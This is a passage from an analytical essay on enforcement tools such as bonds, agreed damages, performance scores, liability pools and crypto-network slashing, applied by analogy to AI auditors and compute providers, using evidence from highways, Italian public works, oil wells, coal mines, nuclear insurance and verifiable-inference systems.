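California has tried a stronger incentive, in which builders bid on time as well as price. If the state values each day at $10,000, a bid of $5.3 million and 60 days counts as $5.9 million and beats a bid of $5 million and 100 days, which counts as $6 million. The working paper *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) estimated that the policy had benefited drivers by $359 million more than it cost builders, or 6.8 percent of the contracts' total value. Some builders ordered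 materials at rush prices and worked around the clock. State inspectors found no more quality violations on these contracts than on ordinary ones.

The estimated gain from going further depends heavily on the model. The working paper put the gain from an ideal policy at $1.52 billion, or 29 percent of the contracts' value. The published version, *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), put the gain from switching every contract to the efficient design at $1.14 billion, or nearly 22 percent.

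This approach would suit a customer waiting for a cluster of processors. Providers could bid a price and a delivery date, and the customer could add to each price the cost of renting substitutes until that date. The customer would still have to enforce the date. Minnesota rarely collects its penalties because the project engineer can waive them once the road is safe to use. A customer with 180 of its 200 processors working might also waive the penalties, especially if it depended on the provider for repairs.

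### Slow courts and late buildings

A customer may also give up agreed damages because collecting them is too much trouble. In Italy between 2000 and 2006, for example, the law required every public works contract to include a daily penalty of 0.03 to 0.1 percent of the price, up to a total of 10 percent. Officials could deduct the penalty from the final payment, but the contractor could then sue to get the money back. During the case, a new building such as a nursery school might stay closed, and voters would probably blame the mayor.

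Suppose a town expects such a case to cost it €30,000 in legal fees and public anger. The penalty is €500 a day, and judges wrongly return a fifth of it on average. Each day of delay is then worth €400 to the town in court, so defending the deduction makes sense only after

€30,000 ÷ €400 = 75 days

A contractor that understands this can finish up to 75 days late without paying damages. If a slower court raises the town's cost to €40,000, the contractor can finish up to 100 days late.

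About 85 percent of 40,521 Italian public works contracts from those years finished after the deadline, and the average delay across all the contracts was 153 days. Civil trials took 889 days on average, ranging from 205 to 2,221 days depending on the province and year.

When trials in a province became about 294 days longer, its public works finished roughly 5 to 7 days later. This small effect appears only if the calculation lets it weaken as trials get very long. A different method, which predicts the length of trials from the number of judges and court staff seven years earlier, gives a delay of about 27 days. Slow courts may well cause delays, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The contract records show how late the builders were but not whether officials deducted the penalties, so the explanation about lawsuits is partly a guess.

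Two other patterns fit that explanation. Slow courts had a stronger effect on larger contracts, where a builder usually knows much more about the work than the judge does. Officials in places with slow courts also held back a slightly larger share of the price until the end, presumably because they trusted withholding payment more than suing. Big companies won somewhat more of the contracts in those places, perhaps because they have their own lawyers.

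Weak enforcement can affect how firms bid. In *Contract Enforcement and Productive Efficiency*, Ryan studied auctions for India's largest power projects, where bidders could link their future price to the cost of coal. Politically connected firms linked less of their price. This left them exposed if coal became expensive, which gave them a reason to ask for better terms later, and such renegotiation was common. A compute provider could similarly offer a fixed price that it can't honour if electricity costs rise, then seek to renegotiate.

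The Italian evidence is discouraging for AI audits. Lateness is easy to prove in court, yet officials still seem to have excused late builders. An auditor's carelessness would be much harder to prove, so a customer would probably not pursue a claim unless it already held the auditor's collateral.

### Scoring past performance

In 2007 a large Italian water and power company began checking its contractors' work on street lighting and electrical substations against a list of 136 quality and safety requirements (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016, *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*). Three months later, the company announced that it would turn the results into a score for each contractor. In future auctions, price would count for 75 percent of a bid and the score for 25 percent. The score affected only a contractor's chances of winning future work.

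Contractors met 25 percent of the requirements before the announcement, and more than 80 percent after five meetings at which the company explained the system. (A later version of the paper, from Decarolis and colleagues, gives 90 percent.) The company had not yet used the scores to award any contracts, so the contractors were responding only to the prospect that it would. Almost all contractors improved, and they improved most on the requirements that counted most towards the score. Lateness and extra costs, which the company did not score, did not get worse.

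This effect is much larger than the one Giuffrida and Rovigatti found for bonds, but the two studies measure different things. Contractors can start using helmets and barriers within a week, which is easier than finishing a building sooner. Decarolis and colleagues also had no comparison group for this part of the study, because only one company did the checks. Some contractors may have improved only because they had learned what the inspectors were looking for. Still, it is hard to see what else would have caused such a large change in two years.

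Decarolis and colleagues could compare the company's prices with those of other public buyers in Italy. Prices fell at first, probably because a contractor had to win a job before it could earn a score. They rose once most contractors had good scores. The eventual increase was between zero and 9 percent of the most the company was willing to pay. At 9 percent, the scheme cost €2.4 million a year. The company's engineers had a statistical model linking safety violations to deaths, and the researchers used it to value the lives saved at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year. They left out non-fatal injuries and better workmanship, which would add to the benefit.

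Most of the improvement came from the same contractors behaving better. Some firms left the market, but their exits didn't coincide with the announcements. They also looked much like the firms that stopped working for a similar company that had no such scheme. Firms that bid both before and after the announcement stopped making suspiciously low offers. The prospect of a bad score seems to have discouraged reckless bids, as bonds do in Calveras and colleagues' model.

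A standards body could score AI auditors in a similar way. It could check whether an auditor ran every agreed test, kept its logs and disclosed its financial ties, and publish the results for future customers. This would cost an honest auditor far less than locking up $1 million. It would work less well if the customers were developers who preferred lenient auditors, because they could ignore the scores or even choose auditors with low ones. The body might then have to choose the auditors itself, as the Italian company chose its contractors.

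Scores also work only if suppliers want to keep the same identity, so they would do little to deter a compute provider that can easily replace its key.

### When a fine becomes a price

Agreed damages can also change how people think about a broken promise. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

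At the centres with fines, the number of parents who came late rose over the first few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed at that level when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks. There was no similar change at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have worried about what the centre would do if they were often late, then inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen.

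The study covered only ten day-care centres, and the fine was tiny next to a monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. A fine of 200 shekels might well have worked. People who have paid a fine can also become more careful. Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues, in *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior* (2012), found that customers of a video-rental business who had paid a late fee were more likely to return their next films on time. Larger fees had more effect, though the effect faded. Those customers had always faced late fees, while the parents in Haifa had previously relied on goodwill.

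Wilkinson-Ryan tested the same idea on contracts in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010). In online questionnaires, she asked people to imagine signing a contract and then getting a better offer from someone else. They were more willing to break the contract if it contained a liquidated damages clause than if it left damages to the law. Many people seem to regard breaking a promise as wrong even when they would compensate the other side, and the clause makes breaking the contract feel more like an option they can pay for.

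The answers were hypothetical, and the respondents were not managers of construction firms or data centres. Companies that negotiate large contracts may already think about breach in terms of cost. But many AI auditors are small nonprofits whose staff care about the work, so they may respond more like the parents in Haifa. If a clause charges them $500 for each day a safety report is late, they could conclude that lateness is acceptable at that price.

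In both experiments, everyone could see the breach. A compute provider that sells a customer's reserved processors to a higher bidder knows it will have to pay damages, so it can treat them as a price. But an auditor that skims the evidence expects nobody to notice, so it doesn't expect to pay. Agreed damages might still make the auditor feel less guilty, but neither experiment tested that.

If a customer worries that its supplier will treat paying damages as permission to breach, the contract could, for example, let the customer terminate after repeated breaches or require the supplier to report them to future customers. The highway evidence suggests that a large enough daily charge deters delay even without such terms, at least among firms that have no strong feelings about being late.

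### What a test of auditors would need

None of these studies measures how carefully an auditor works. The firms all had names and addresses, and an outsider could see whether they had finished a road or put up a safety barrier. The Italian checklist comes closest to measuring care, but a contractor could satisfy it by taking 136 visible steps.

Testing whether a bond makes auditors more careful requires cases in which the right answer is known. A researcher could plant flaws in AI systems, randomly assign auditors to work with or without a bond, and count the flaws each group finds. If auditors found 60 percent of the flaws without a bond and 75 percent with one, the experiment would need about 300 separate flaws, half for each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each auditor examined several flaws, because a careless auditor would tend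 to miss many of them.

The experiment would be difficult to run with so few auditors, who would also have to agree to it. Auditors who know that someone has planted flaws will probably look harder than usual, with or without a bond.

Compute providers would be much easier to study. A marketplace could require deposits from a random half of its providers, then secretly test all of them for substituted models. With TokenRhythm Technologies' test, checking thousands of providers would cost a few hundred dollars. Comparing the two halves would show whether deposits reduce the cheating that the test can detect.

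## Records of bonds that were too small or backed by nothing

Most of the builders in these studies had bonds that would have paid out. US regulators have relied for decades on bonds from oil and coal companies to pay for cleaning up wells and mines, but many of those bonds covered only a small part of the cost.

### Oil and gas wells

A company that drills on US federal land must eventually plug its wells and restore the ground. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages the drilling leases, takes a bond before work starts and returns it after the clean-up, often decades later. If the company disappears and nobody else is liable, the BLM pays any clean-up costs the bond does not cover.

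In 2018 the US Bureau of Land Management held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well, according to *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Cleaning up a typical low-cost well took about $20,000, and a typical high-cost one about $145,000. GAO could match just under half of the bonds to particular wells. Of the matched bonds, 84 percent, which backed 99.5 percent of the matched wells, were too small to pay for cleanup even if every well was low-cost.

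Most bonds were at the legal minimum, which was set in the 1950s and 1960s and did not depend on the number of wells. One bond covered 6,654 wells. Suppose an operator has deposited $10,000 for ten wells on one lease that are cheap to clean up. The operator would have to spend $200,000 on cleanup to get its $10,000 back, so it saves $190,000 by walking away, unless the BLM can collect from the operator's other assets.

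In 2024 the BLM raised the minimums because, as the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Final Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Rule General Fact sheet* (2024) explains, the old bonds neither covered the cost of clean-up nor gave companies enough reason to do it. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, cites a BLM estimate of $71,000 for the average clean-up. At that price even the new minimums fall well short for a bond that covers an average number of wells:

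| Bond covers | Average wells per bond, 2018 | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum set in 2024 | Clean-up at $71,000 a well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | 10 | $10,000 | $150,000 | $710,000 |
| One state | 49 | $25,000 | $500,000 | $3.5 million |
| Whole country | 374 | $150,000 | Abolished | $26.6 million |

But for an operator with a single cheap well, $150,000 is more than seven times the clean-up cost, so a flat minimum will be too high or too low for almost every operator.

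The increase may not last. The BLM first gave operators another year, until June 2027, to bring their statewide bonds up to $500,000. Then the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), published in June, proposed returning the minimums to $10,000 and $25,000. Comments closed on 24 August, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The BLM argues that large bonds tie up capital, and that many small operators can't get them because sureties want substantial collateral and high premiums. It accepts that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up, but plans to review every bond at least once every five years and raise those that are too low.

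The BLM already had that power and a similar five-year policy in 2018, when GAO found that 82 percent of bonds were at the minimum. It has since tightened the reviews, and an operator with more than half its wells idle must now post a bond for the full liability. Such an operator may have little income to pay for one. The BLM can refuse new leases to a company that does not increase its bond, but this does nothing about the wells the company has already drilled.

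The cost of cleaning up wells is fairly easy to estimate. Officials can count the wells, and they have thousands of cost estimates, though these range from $3,096 to $603,000 per well. The bonds were still too small by a factor of about ten, or almost seventy on the higher estimate. A legislature setting a minimum bond for AI auditors would have much less information, and it might then leave the amount unchanged for 60 years.

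### What happened when Texas required more cover

Better financial cover can change how companies behave. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas firms to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for from their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based the premium on a firm's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The requirement therefore worked much like a surety's credit check.

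*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large firms responded. If small firms had been judgment-proof, they should have changed their behavior the most, since large firms could already pay for most accidents.

The small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production stopped, but Boomhower suggests it may have been costing society more than it was worth. This is the clearest evidence that requiring judgment-proof firms to carry cover can reduce harm, and it comes from a real industry rather than a model. Part of the improvement presumably came from risky firms shrinking or leaving. That is a benefit of screening and does not show that the remaining firms became more careful.

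A similar law would be harder to apply to AI auditors. Texas insurers could look up a driller's past spills, but an auditor's past mistakes may never have been discovered.

### Moving the liability to a weaker company

A company can also escape a clean-up bill by selling the well. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) covers hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Companies often transferred wells as the wells aged and earned less, and the least valuable ones were especially likely to go to firms with low revenue. Transferred wells produced about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

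Some of these sales may be innocent, since a small firm with low overheads can profit from a well that a large one would close. But the buyer may be worth less than the clean-up will cost. On federal land, the seller remains liable only for clean-up obligations that arose before the BLM approved the transfer.

ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, which took over ageing oil fields in New Mexico in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years. Its managers moved assets and liabilities between companies they ran. Many of the 401 wells that remain are idle.

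In such cases the supplier's assets are hard to bound because they can be moved. A surety that approved a compute provider in January might find by June that a sister company owned the processors and held the customers' prepayments. The surety could forbid such transfers in the repayment agreement, or make the sister company sign it too, but it would have to notice the transfer in time. An AI auditor can be left without assets even more easily than a compute provider, because its staff can resign and open a new firm within days, leaving the old one with the liability and little to pay it with.

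### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

US law also requires coal companies to restore the land they mine. Some could self-bond, which means promising to pay from their own funds instead of buying a bond or depositing collateral. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017) compared the rules for coal, other minerals, oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only surface coal mines could self-bond.

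A self-bond has no third party behind it, so it gives the regulator only a claim against a company that already owed the clean-up. It saves the company the premium, and it can look reasonable when the company is large and profitable. HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up* reported that Peabody Energy, one of the biggest coal producers, had guaranteed nearly $1.4 billion of its own obligations this way.

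Peabody, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt within ten months in 2015 and 2016. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016), they had about $3.6 billion of self-bonds between them. The states had to compete with other creditors in bankruptcy, and a judge could decide how much each received.

Taxpayers did not end up with the bill, though it "nearly fell" on them (Wyoming Public Media, 2018). The public did lose money on a related obligation, the benefits that coal companies owe to miners with black lung disease. When a company can't pay, a federal trust fund takes over. A fact sheet from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020) reports GAO's finding that the bankruptcies of Alpha and two other companies, James River and Patriot, moved $865 million of these liabilities to the fund.

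These companies published accounts that regulators could read, so the problem didn't depend on concealment. A fall in demand for coal made a default more likely and also reduced the value of the guarantee. A compute provider's pledge of its own processors would have the same weakness. If rental prices halved, the provider might fail, and the processors would be worth much less than when the customer accepted them as security.

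GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) recommended ending self-bonding. It found that coal companies' financial health had become harder to judge, and that other forms of security were no harder to get than before. It is risky for a regulator to wait for signs of trouble before asking for another form of security. Federal officials told GAO that a demand for more money might put a struggling operator out of business, EHS Daily Advisor reports, which would leave the regulator with the clean-up.

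### Individual sureties with doubtful assets

The next group of bonds did have a third party behind them, but its assets might be worth little or nothing. Individuals can act as sureties on US federal contracts by pledging property. Before 2021, the contracting officer decided whether the property was good enough, and an officer who mostly bought roads and buildings may not have known how to value it.

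In *Tip Top Construction v. United States* (2012), a builder offered bonds for road work in the US Virgin Islands. The bonds came from an individual surety who had pledged part of a stockpile of mined coal. The contracting officer rejected the coal as too speculative, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Other individual sureties pledged assets that they did not own or that did not exist. An officer who accepted such a pledge might discover the problem only after the builder had defaulted and subcontractors were asking to be paid.

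Congress changed the law in its defence bill for 2016, and the Federal Register (2021) published the final purchasing rule, which took effect on 16 February 2021. An individual surety may now pledge only US government debt, and the Treasury checks it. Under the Justice Department's version of the rule, a Federal Reserve Bank holds the securities until the work is complete. The surety industry's trade body, NASBP (2021), had lobbied for the change for more than a dozen years. Its members stood to gain because they sell bonds from insurance companies that compete with individual sureties, but the coal is hard to value regardless of their interest.

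The rule deals well with assets that nobody can verify. Without it, an AI supplier might offer shares in a private start-up or a promise of future computing time, which a customer would find as hard to value as the contracting officer found the coal.

This solution is expensive, though, because someone has to hand over $2 million of securities for a $2 million bond, which removes most of a bond's advantage over a deposit. The Treasury also checks only that the $2 million is there. If the failure costs $20 million, the other $18 million is as uncertain as before.

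### Small bonds from rich suppliers

Large oil companies tended to have the smallest bonds for their size. In 2018, nationwide bonds, which these companies were the most likely to hold, came to $890 per well, compared with $2,691 for bonds on a single lease. Losing a $150,000 bond would matter little to a company with thousands of wells.

A rich supplier doesn't necessarily need a larger bond than a poor one. If skipping a test saves an auditor $50,000 but is certain to cost it $60,000 in penalties, the test is worth running whether the auditor has $100,000 or $100 million. A small bond fails when the supplier has more to gain from a breach, and rich suppliers often do because a breach could help their other businesses. Someone might even attack a network to profit from the fall in its token's price, which the next section discusses.

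The beneficiary of a rich supplier's bond can also sue for any loss the bond does not cover, if it knows whom to sue and where the assets are. Against a well-known cloud company, this right may be worth far more than the bond. If the beneficiary cannot reach the supplier's assets, it can recover only the bond, which may be too small to influence the supplier at all.

### Parent guarantees and limits on activity

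One remedy for a subsidiary with no assets is to make its parent company sign a guarantee. This would suit data centres, which developers often place in separate companies so that the failure of one does not bring down the others. A customer who rented processors from such a company could then claim against the whole group.

The parent's guarantee is still only a promise from a company that might fail, as Peabody did. It should continue after the parent sells the subsidiary, or at least until the buyer has provided equivalent security. Otherwise the parent could escape its obligation by selling, as the oil companies did. Independent nonprofits such as METR have no parent to provide a guarantee. An auditor would hardly be independent if the AI developer that hired it guaranteed its liabilities, though the developer may have plenty of money to do so.

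The size of a bond could also limit how much a supplier may do. GAO suggested that a bond could grow with each new well and shrink as the operator cleaned up old ones. At $71,000 a well, an operator with $710,000 posted could have ten wells. To drill an eleventh, it would have to add $71,000 or plug one of the ten first. Unlike a flat bond, this gives the operator a reason to clean up promptly.

The same limit could work for prepaid computing. If a provider had a $5 million bond and owed customers $5 million in prepaid processor time, it could take no more prepayments until it delivered some of that time or increased the bond. The limit would protect customers' prepayments, but it would not cover a start-up's losses if its product launch failed because the processors stopped working.

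Audits are harder to limit in this way because the number of audits is a poor measure of the possible harm. An auditor might check 50 customer-service chatbots in a year and then one model that could help someone attack a power grid. A regulator could count that model as equal to 1,000 chatbots, or 100,000, but would have no good way to choose between those numbers.

### The nuclear liability pool

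For harm too large for any one supplier, an industry can share the cost. US nuclear plants have done so under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957. The owner of a large plant first buys $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to a limit of about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors in the pool, this layer comes to

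95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

An accident that caused $2 billion of damage to the public would use up the $500 million of insurance, and each reactor's owner would owe about $15.8 million of the remaining $1.5 billion. If the damage exceeded the insurance and the owners' maximum payments combined, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, could collect up to another 5 percent of the maximum payment for each reactor, which would bring the total available to a little over $16 billion.

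The owners pay the $15 billion in annual instalments after an accident. Nobody has to set the money aside in advance, so the pool avoids most of the cost of idle capital, but it depends on whether the owners can be found and made to pay. The regulator licenses every reactor and knows who owns it, and one unit at San Onofre in California remains in the pool even though it no longer operates.

The pool is weak as a deterrent because a careless owner pays no more than the careful ones. In the $2 billion example, the owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same $15.8 million towards the shared layer as everyone else. It would also lose its reactor, which is presumably a much stronger reason to be careful. The other owners have some reason to press for better safety across the industry, since they would have to help pay for its worst accident.

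The pool also does not fully cover the largest accidents. The act limits the industry's liability, partly to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and Congress decides what help to provide beyond that limit. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion. That figure includes dismantling the plant, which is not a claim by the public, but compensation and decontamination alone would have exceeded the American pool several times over.

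AI developers could probably fund a pool of this kind, but auditors could not. Ten developers that each promised up to $2 billion would provide up to $20 billion. Thirty auditors that each promised $2 million would provide only $60 million, and a single bad failure could bankrupt the careful auditors along with the careless one. A regulator might therefore put developers in the pool and use a smaller bond to hold each auditor to specific duties, such as running the agreed tests.

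Pools work best when their members are unlikely to fail together. Some coal states have pools for mine clean-up, which may be partly funded by taxes on coal production, according to GAO's *Surface Coal Mining*. When demand for coal falls, the tax brings in less just as more companies abandon their mines. An AI pool could have the same problem if a serious accident led governments to shut down similar models across the industry, because developers would owe contributions just as they lost much of their income. Anonymous compute providers could not join a pool that collects contributions after an accident, because nobody would know whom to bill.

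## What happens when pseudonymous suppliers post stakes

Some computer networks already take work from suppliers whom nobody could bill or sue. Each supplier locks up a stake, often in the network's own currency, before starting work, and the network's software confiscates some or all of the stake if the supplier breaks a rule. People who run these networks call this slashing.

### A supplier that is only a key

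A surety can't check the finances of a supplier known only by a cryptographic key, or recover money from it after paying a claim, so it would want the full amount of any bond up front. The customer might as well hold that deposit itself and save the premium.

The threat of losing future work is weaker too. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies strangers who deal with one another repeatedly and can change their names for free. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly until the newcomers build up a record, which the paper calls paying their dues. The paper also proves that when people sometimes make honest mistakes, no other arrangement supports much more cooperation.

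A compute network could charge newcomers dues by paying new accounts half price for their first 1,000 jobs. If the full price is 10 cents a job, starting again with a new account costs a supplier $50. This deters suppliers from cheating for $40 and then switching accounts, but not from cheating for $60. Every honest newcomer also loses the $50. An entry fee of $50 would have the same effect but would also keep out people who do not have the money.

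When identities are easy to create, a common way of checking answers also becomes unreliable. A customer might send the same question to three accounts and accept the majority answer, but one person who owns two of the accounts can decide the result. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Many networks therefore weight votes by money staked instead of counting accounts, so splitting $90,000 among 900 keys gives someone no more votes than putting it all behind one.

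A pseudonymous supplier's deposit therefore has to provide the whole penalty. The risk of losing future work would help deter a named builder from leaving out the steel, but a builder known only by a cryptographic key would have to lock up the full $870,000.

### Slashing on Ethereum and Filecoin

Ethereum, a network that records payments and contracts, has used slashing since 2020. Its suppliers, called validators, vote on which transactions took place and in what order. Each locks up at least 32 units of the network's currency, ETH, worth about $140,000 in September 2025.

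All the offences involve a validator contradicting itself, according to eth2book's *Slashing*, part of a guide to the network's design. A validator might sign two different blocks of transactions for the same moment, or cast two conflicting votes. The two signed messages are enough to prove the offence, because any computer can check the signatures and only someone with the validator's key could have made them.

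An isolated contradiction costs a validator little. Ethereum's specification sets the first penalty at 1/4,096 of the stake, or about $34 on a stake of 32 ETH. The network also expels the validator and holds the rest of its stake for about 36 days, charging it for the votes it misses. The penalty rises if many validators break the rules within 18 days of one another. Each then loses a share of its stake equal to three times the offenders' combined share of all stakes, so each loses 3 percent if together they hold 1 percent, and everything if they hold a third. The designers reasoned that an isolated contradiction poses little threat, while many validators contradicting themselves at once might be attacking the network.

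The first penalty reached about 1 ETH before a recent upgrade cut it sharply, according to *Slashing on Ethereum* by Rated, a company that tracks validators. The same upgrade let one validator hold as much as 2,048 ETH. At the old rate of 1/32, a validator that large would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake. This risk was the main objection to larger stakes, so Neuder and Monnot (2023) had proposed a lighter first penalty for large validators in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*.

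According to Rated's *Slashings*, the network had slashed 573 keys on 151 separate days by June 2026. That is about one in 2,000 of the well over a million validators since the start. The largest incident involved 77 keys. Two well-known companies, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, account for 207 of the 573.

Almost all of these validators seem to have been careless rather than dishonest. The eth2book guide attributes every known case but one to an operator running the same key on two machines, perhaps as a backup. In September 2025, for example, AMBCrypto reported that 39 validators had been slashed because of operators' errors, including duplicate set-ups left over from a move between hosting companies. These cases show that the software can detect and punish contradictions, but they are much weaker evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows how many validators would have attacked the network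 without the threat of slashing.

Filecoin, a network for storing files, penalises its suppliers far more often. A storage provider posts collateral and must regularly submit a mathematical proof that it still has the data. According to Filecoin's documentation, the provider pays a fee equal to 3.51 days of expected rewards for each day that a block of data is offline. The technical specification, Filecoin's *Sector Faults*, describes a smaller fee, slightly above one day's reward, with the first day free. A provider that fails to report an outage pays more because, according to Filecoin's designers, unannounced outages disrupt customers more and a dishonest provider might escape notice for a while.

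These penalties came to about $789,000 in the third quarter of 2025, or less than 30 cents per terabyte of capacity, based on figures in ChainCatcher's *Messari releases Filecoin Q3 report* (2025). They work much like liquidated damages for downtime, except that the software applies them whatever the reason for the outage. When China restricted cryptocurrency businesses, a court could have excused only the affected providers. The network instead extended the time every provider could stay offline before losing its place from two weeks to six, as the working note *Fault and termination fee structure* describes.

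Compute providers could face similar penalties for downtime, which a computer can also check. Checking whether an AI model's answer is correct is harder, because an answer from a cheaper model doesn't contradict anything the provider has signed.

### Running the model again

One way to check an answer is to run the same model on the same question. Unfortunately, two honest runs can differ. Processors round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can slightly change the result and sometimes the next word. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a system that removes these differences and then slashes operators whose answers don't match:

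1. The customer's request fixes the model, the type of processor, the software versions and the number that seeds any random choices.
2. The operator runs the model and publishes the encrypted question and answer with a signed receipt.
3. For a set period, anyone can challenge the answer.
4. If someone does, the network selects a committee, giving larger stakes a better chance of selection. Its members run the request again and compare the answers byte by byte.
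5. If at least two thirds of the committee get the operator's answer, it stands. Otherwise the network slashes the operator and adopts the committee's majority answer.

The matching works well under controlled conditions. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of processor, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. No runs matched between two generations of Nvidia processors. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing until the engineers turned on error correction, so broken hardware could make an honest operator appear to be cheating.

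These experiments suggest a very low false-flag rate on identical machines. They involved no dishonest operators, and the paper reports no actual challenges or slashing.

The stake such a system needs depends on who might complain. Suppose a betting market pays out $10 million according to an AI model's verdict, and a corrupt operator could take all of it. The losers would probably challenge the verdict. If a false verdict has a 90 percent chance of being overturned, the operator has a 10 percent chance of gaining $10 million, worth $1 million on average. A stake of about $1.1 million, lost if the verdict is overturned, would offset that gain, provided the market doesn't pay until the time for challenges has passed. By contrast, a customer who receives a slightly worse summary may never suspect anything, so someone has to check summaries at random.

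Taking only part of a stake each time an operator is caught cheating creates another problem, because the expected penalty shrinks with the stake. Suppose an operator with a $1,000 stake saves $10 a day by running a cheaper model, and each day has a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of its remaining stake. At first the expected penalty is also $10 a day, so the operator gains nothing on average by cheating. After the network has caught the operator once, the stake is $900 and the expected penalty is $9. After the fifth time, the expected penalty is $5.90, and the operator gains about $4 a day on average.

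Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) calculate in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that an operator under EigenAI's published design could earn 5.4 to 8.2 percent more by cheating than by working honestly, if its stake were only just large enough to deter a single offence. For two similar systems, the figures are between 1.5 and 3.9 percent. These results come from a model of the systems' rules, not from observations of operators cheating.

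Taking the whole stake at the first offence would solve the problem, but a single mistaken flag could then ruin an honest operator. Shang and colleagues instead suggest auditing operators more often after suspicious signs, charging those with bad records more, and keeping stakes at risk for a while after an operator asks to leave. In their simulations, the best steady cheating strategy still gained about 3 percent when the basic penalty was 20 percent of the stake, but the gain disappeared at 30 percent.

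In another test, using nine pairs of real models, substitutes that saved more money generally left a stronger statistical trace. This helps the network because the most tempting swaps are usually the easiest to detect.

### Delayed pay as a stake

An operator needs money to post a stake, and the owner of a single graphics card may have little. Lin and Zhang's Open Inference Market builds up a stake from the worker's earnings by withholding payments.

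Before each job, the worker and the network sign the job's terms. After the worker delivers the answer and the network logs a receipt, a newly published random number determines whether an auditor reruns the job. This prevents the worker from behaving well only on audited jobs and the network from secretly singling out particular workers for audits.

A busy worker has more pending pay at risk, so the network can check a smaller share of its jobs. A worker that does 200 jobs a day has a tenth as much at risk as one that does 2,000, so each of its jobs must be ten times as likely to be checked. Both therefore need the same number of audits, about one every six days. Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety.

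A new worker has no pending pay to lose, so the network always checks the first job. The check misses a tenth of cheats, so losing that one payment isn't quite enough to deter cheating, and the worker also posts a bond of about a ninth of a payment. By the time a worker doing 2,000 jobs a day has built up a full week's pay, the network will have re-run about 21 of its jobs. These checks take the place of Friedman and Resnick's dues, but the network bears most of the cost, and someone who returns under new keys can make it do so each time.

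Whether the system can work at all depends on how often an audit wrongly accuses an honest worker. A worker with 14,000 payments waiting needs at least one audit in 12,600 jobs, on the earlier assumptions that audits catch 90 percent of cheats and that each cheat saves one payment. Lin and Zhang assume that honest workers will tolerate losing up to 1 percent of their income to false flags. If *p* is the share of jobs audited and *f* the false-flag rate, an honest worker loses on average

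*p* × *f* × 14,000 payments per job

and this must not exceed 0.01. At a false-flag rate of 0.1 percent, the network can audit up to one job in 1,400. At 1 percent, it can audit no more than one in 14,000, which is too few to stop cheating:

| False-flag rate | Fewest audits that deter cheating | Most audits honest workers accept | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 1,400 | Yes |
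| 1% | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 14,000 | No |

The highest false-flag rate that works here is 0.9 percent. Holding pay for longer would not change this. If the network held two weeks' pay, it could audit half as often, but each false flag would cost an honest worker twice as much. Lin and Zhang prove that the number of jobs and the length of the delay drop out of the calculation, leaving

false-flag rate ÷ detection rate ≤ acceptable loss of income ÷ gain from cheating

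where the gain is a share of the payment. The 1 percent failure depends on the chosen tolerance. If workers would accept losing 2 percent of their income, a false-flag rate of 1 percent would be good enough. But if the network used a test that caught 69 percent of cheats and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of honest workers, as TokenRhythm Technologies' test did in its worst cases, honest workers would lose at least 10 percent of their income.

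Lin and Zhang also tried BeeNet, a live network that holds pay for seven days and re-runs some jobs. They sent 32 requests and received an answer to each. Sixteen requests designed to have predictable answers gave identical text for each of the two models used. Every response came from hardware with the same label, so the trial did not show how answers from different home computers would compare. It also did not measure how often BeeNet catches cheats.

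At BeeNet's prices, such a stake can be less than a dollar. BeeNet pays owners about 5.6 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. If each job produces 1,000 tokens, a worker with 14,000 pending payments has 78 cents at stake. That may be enough to deter someone from cheating to save a little electricity, but a rival company could easily offer more than that for a false answer.

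### Who checks the auditors

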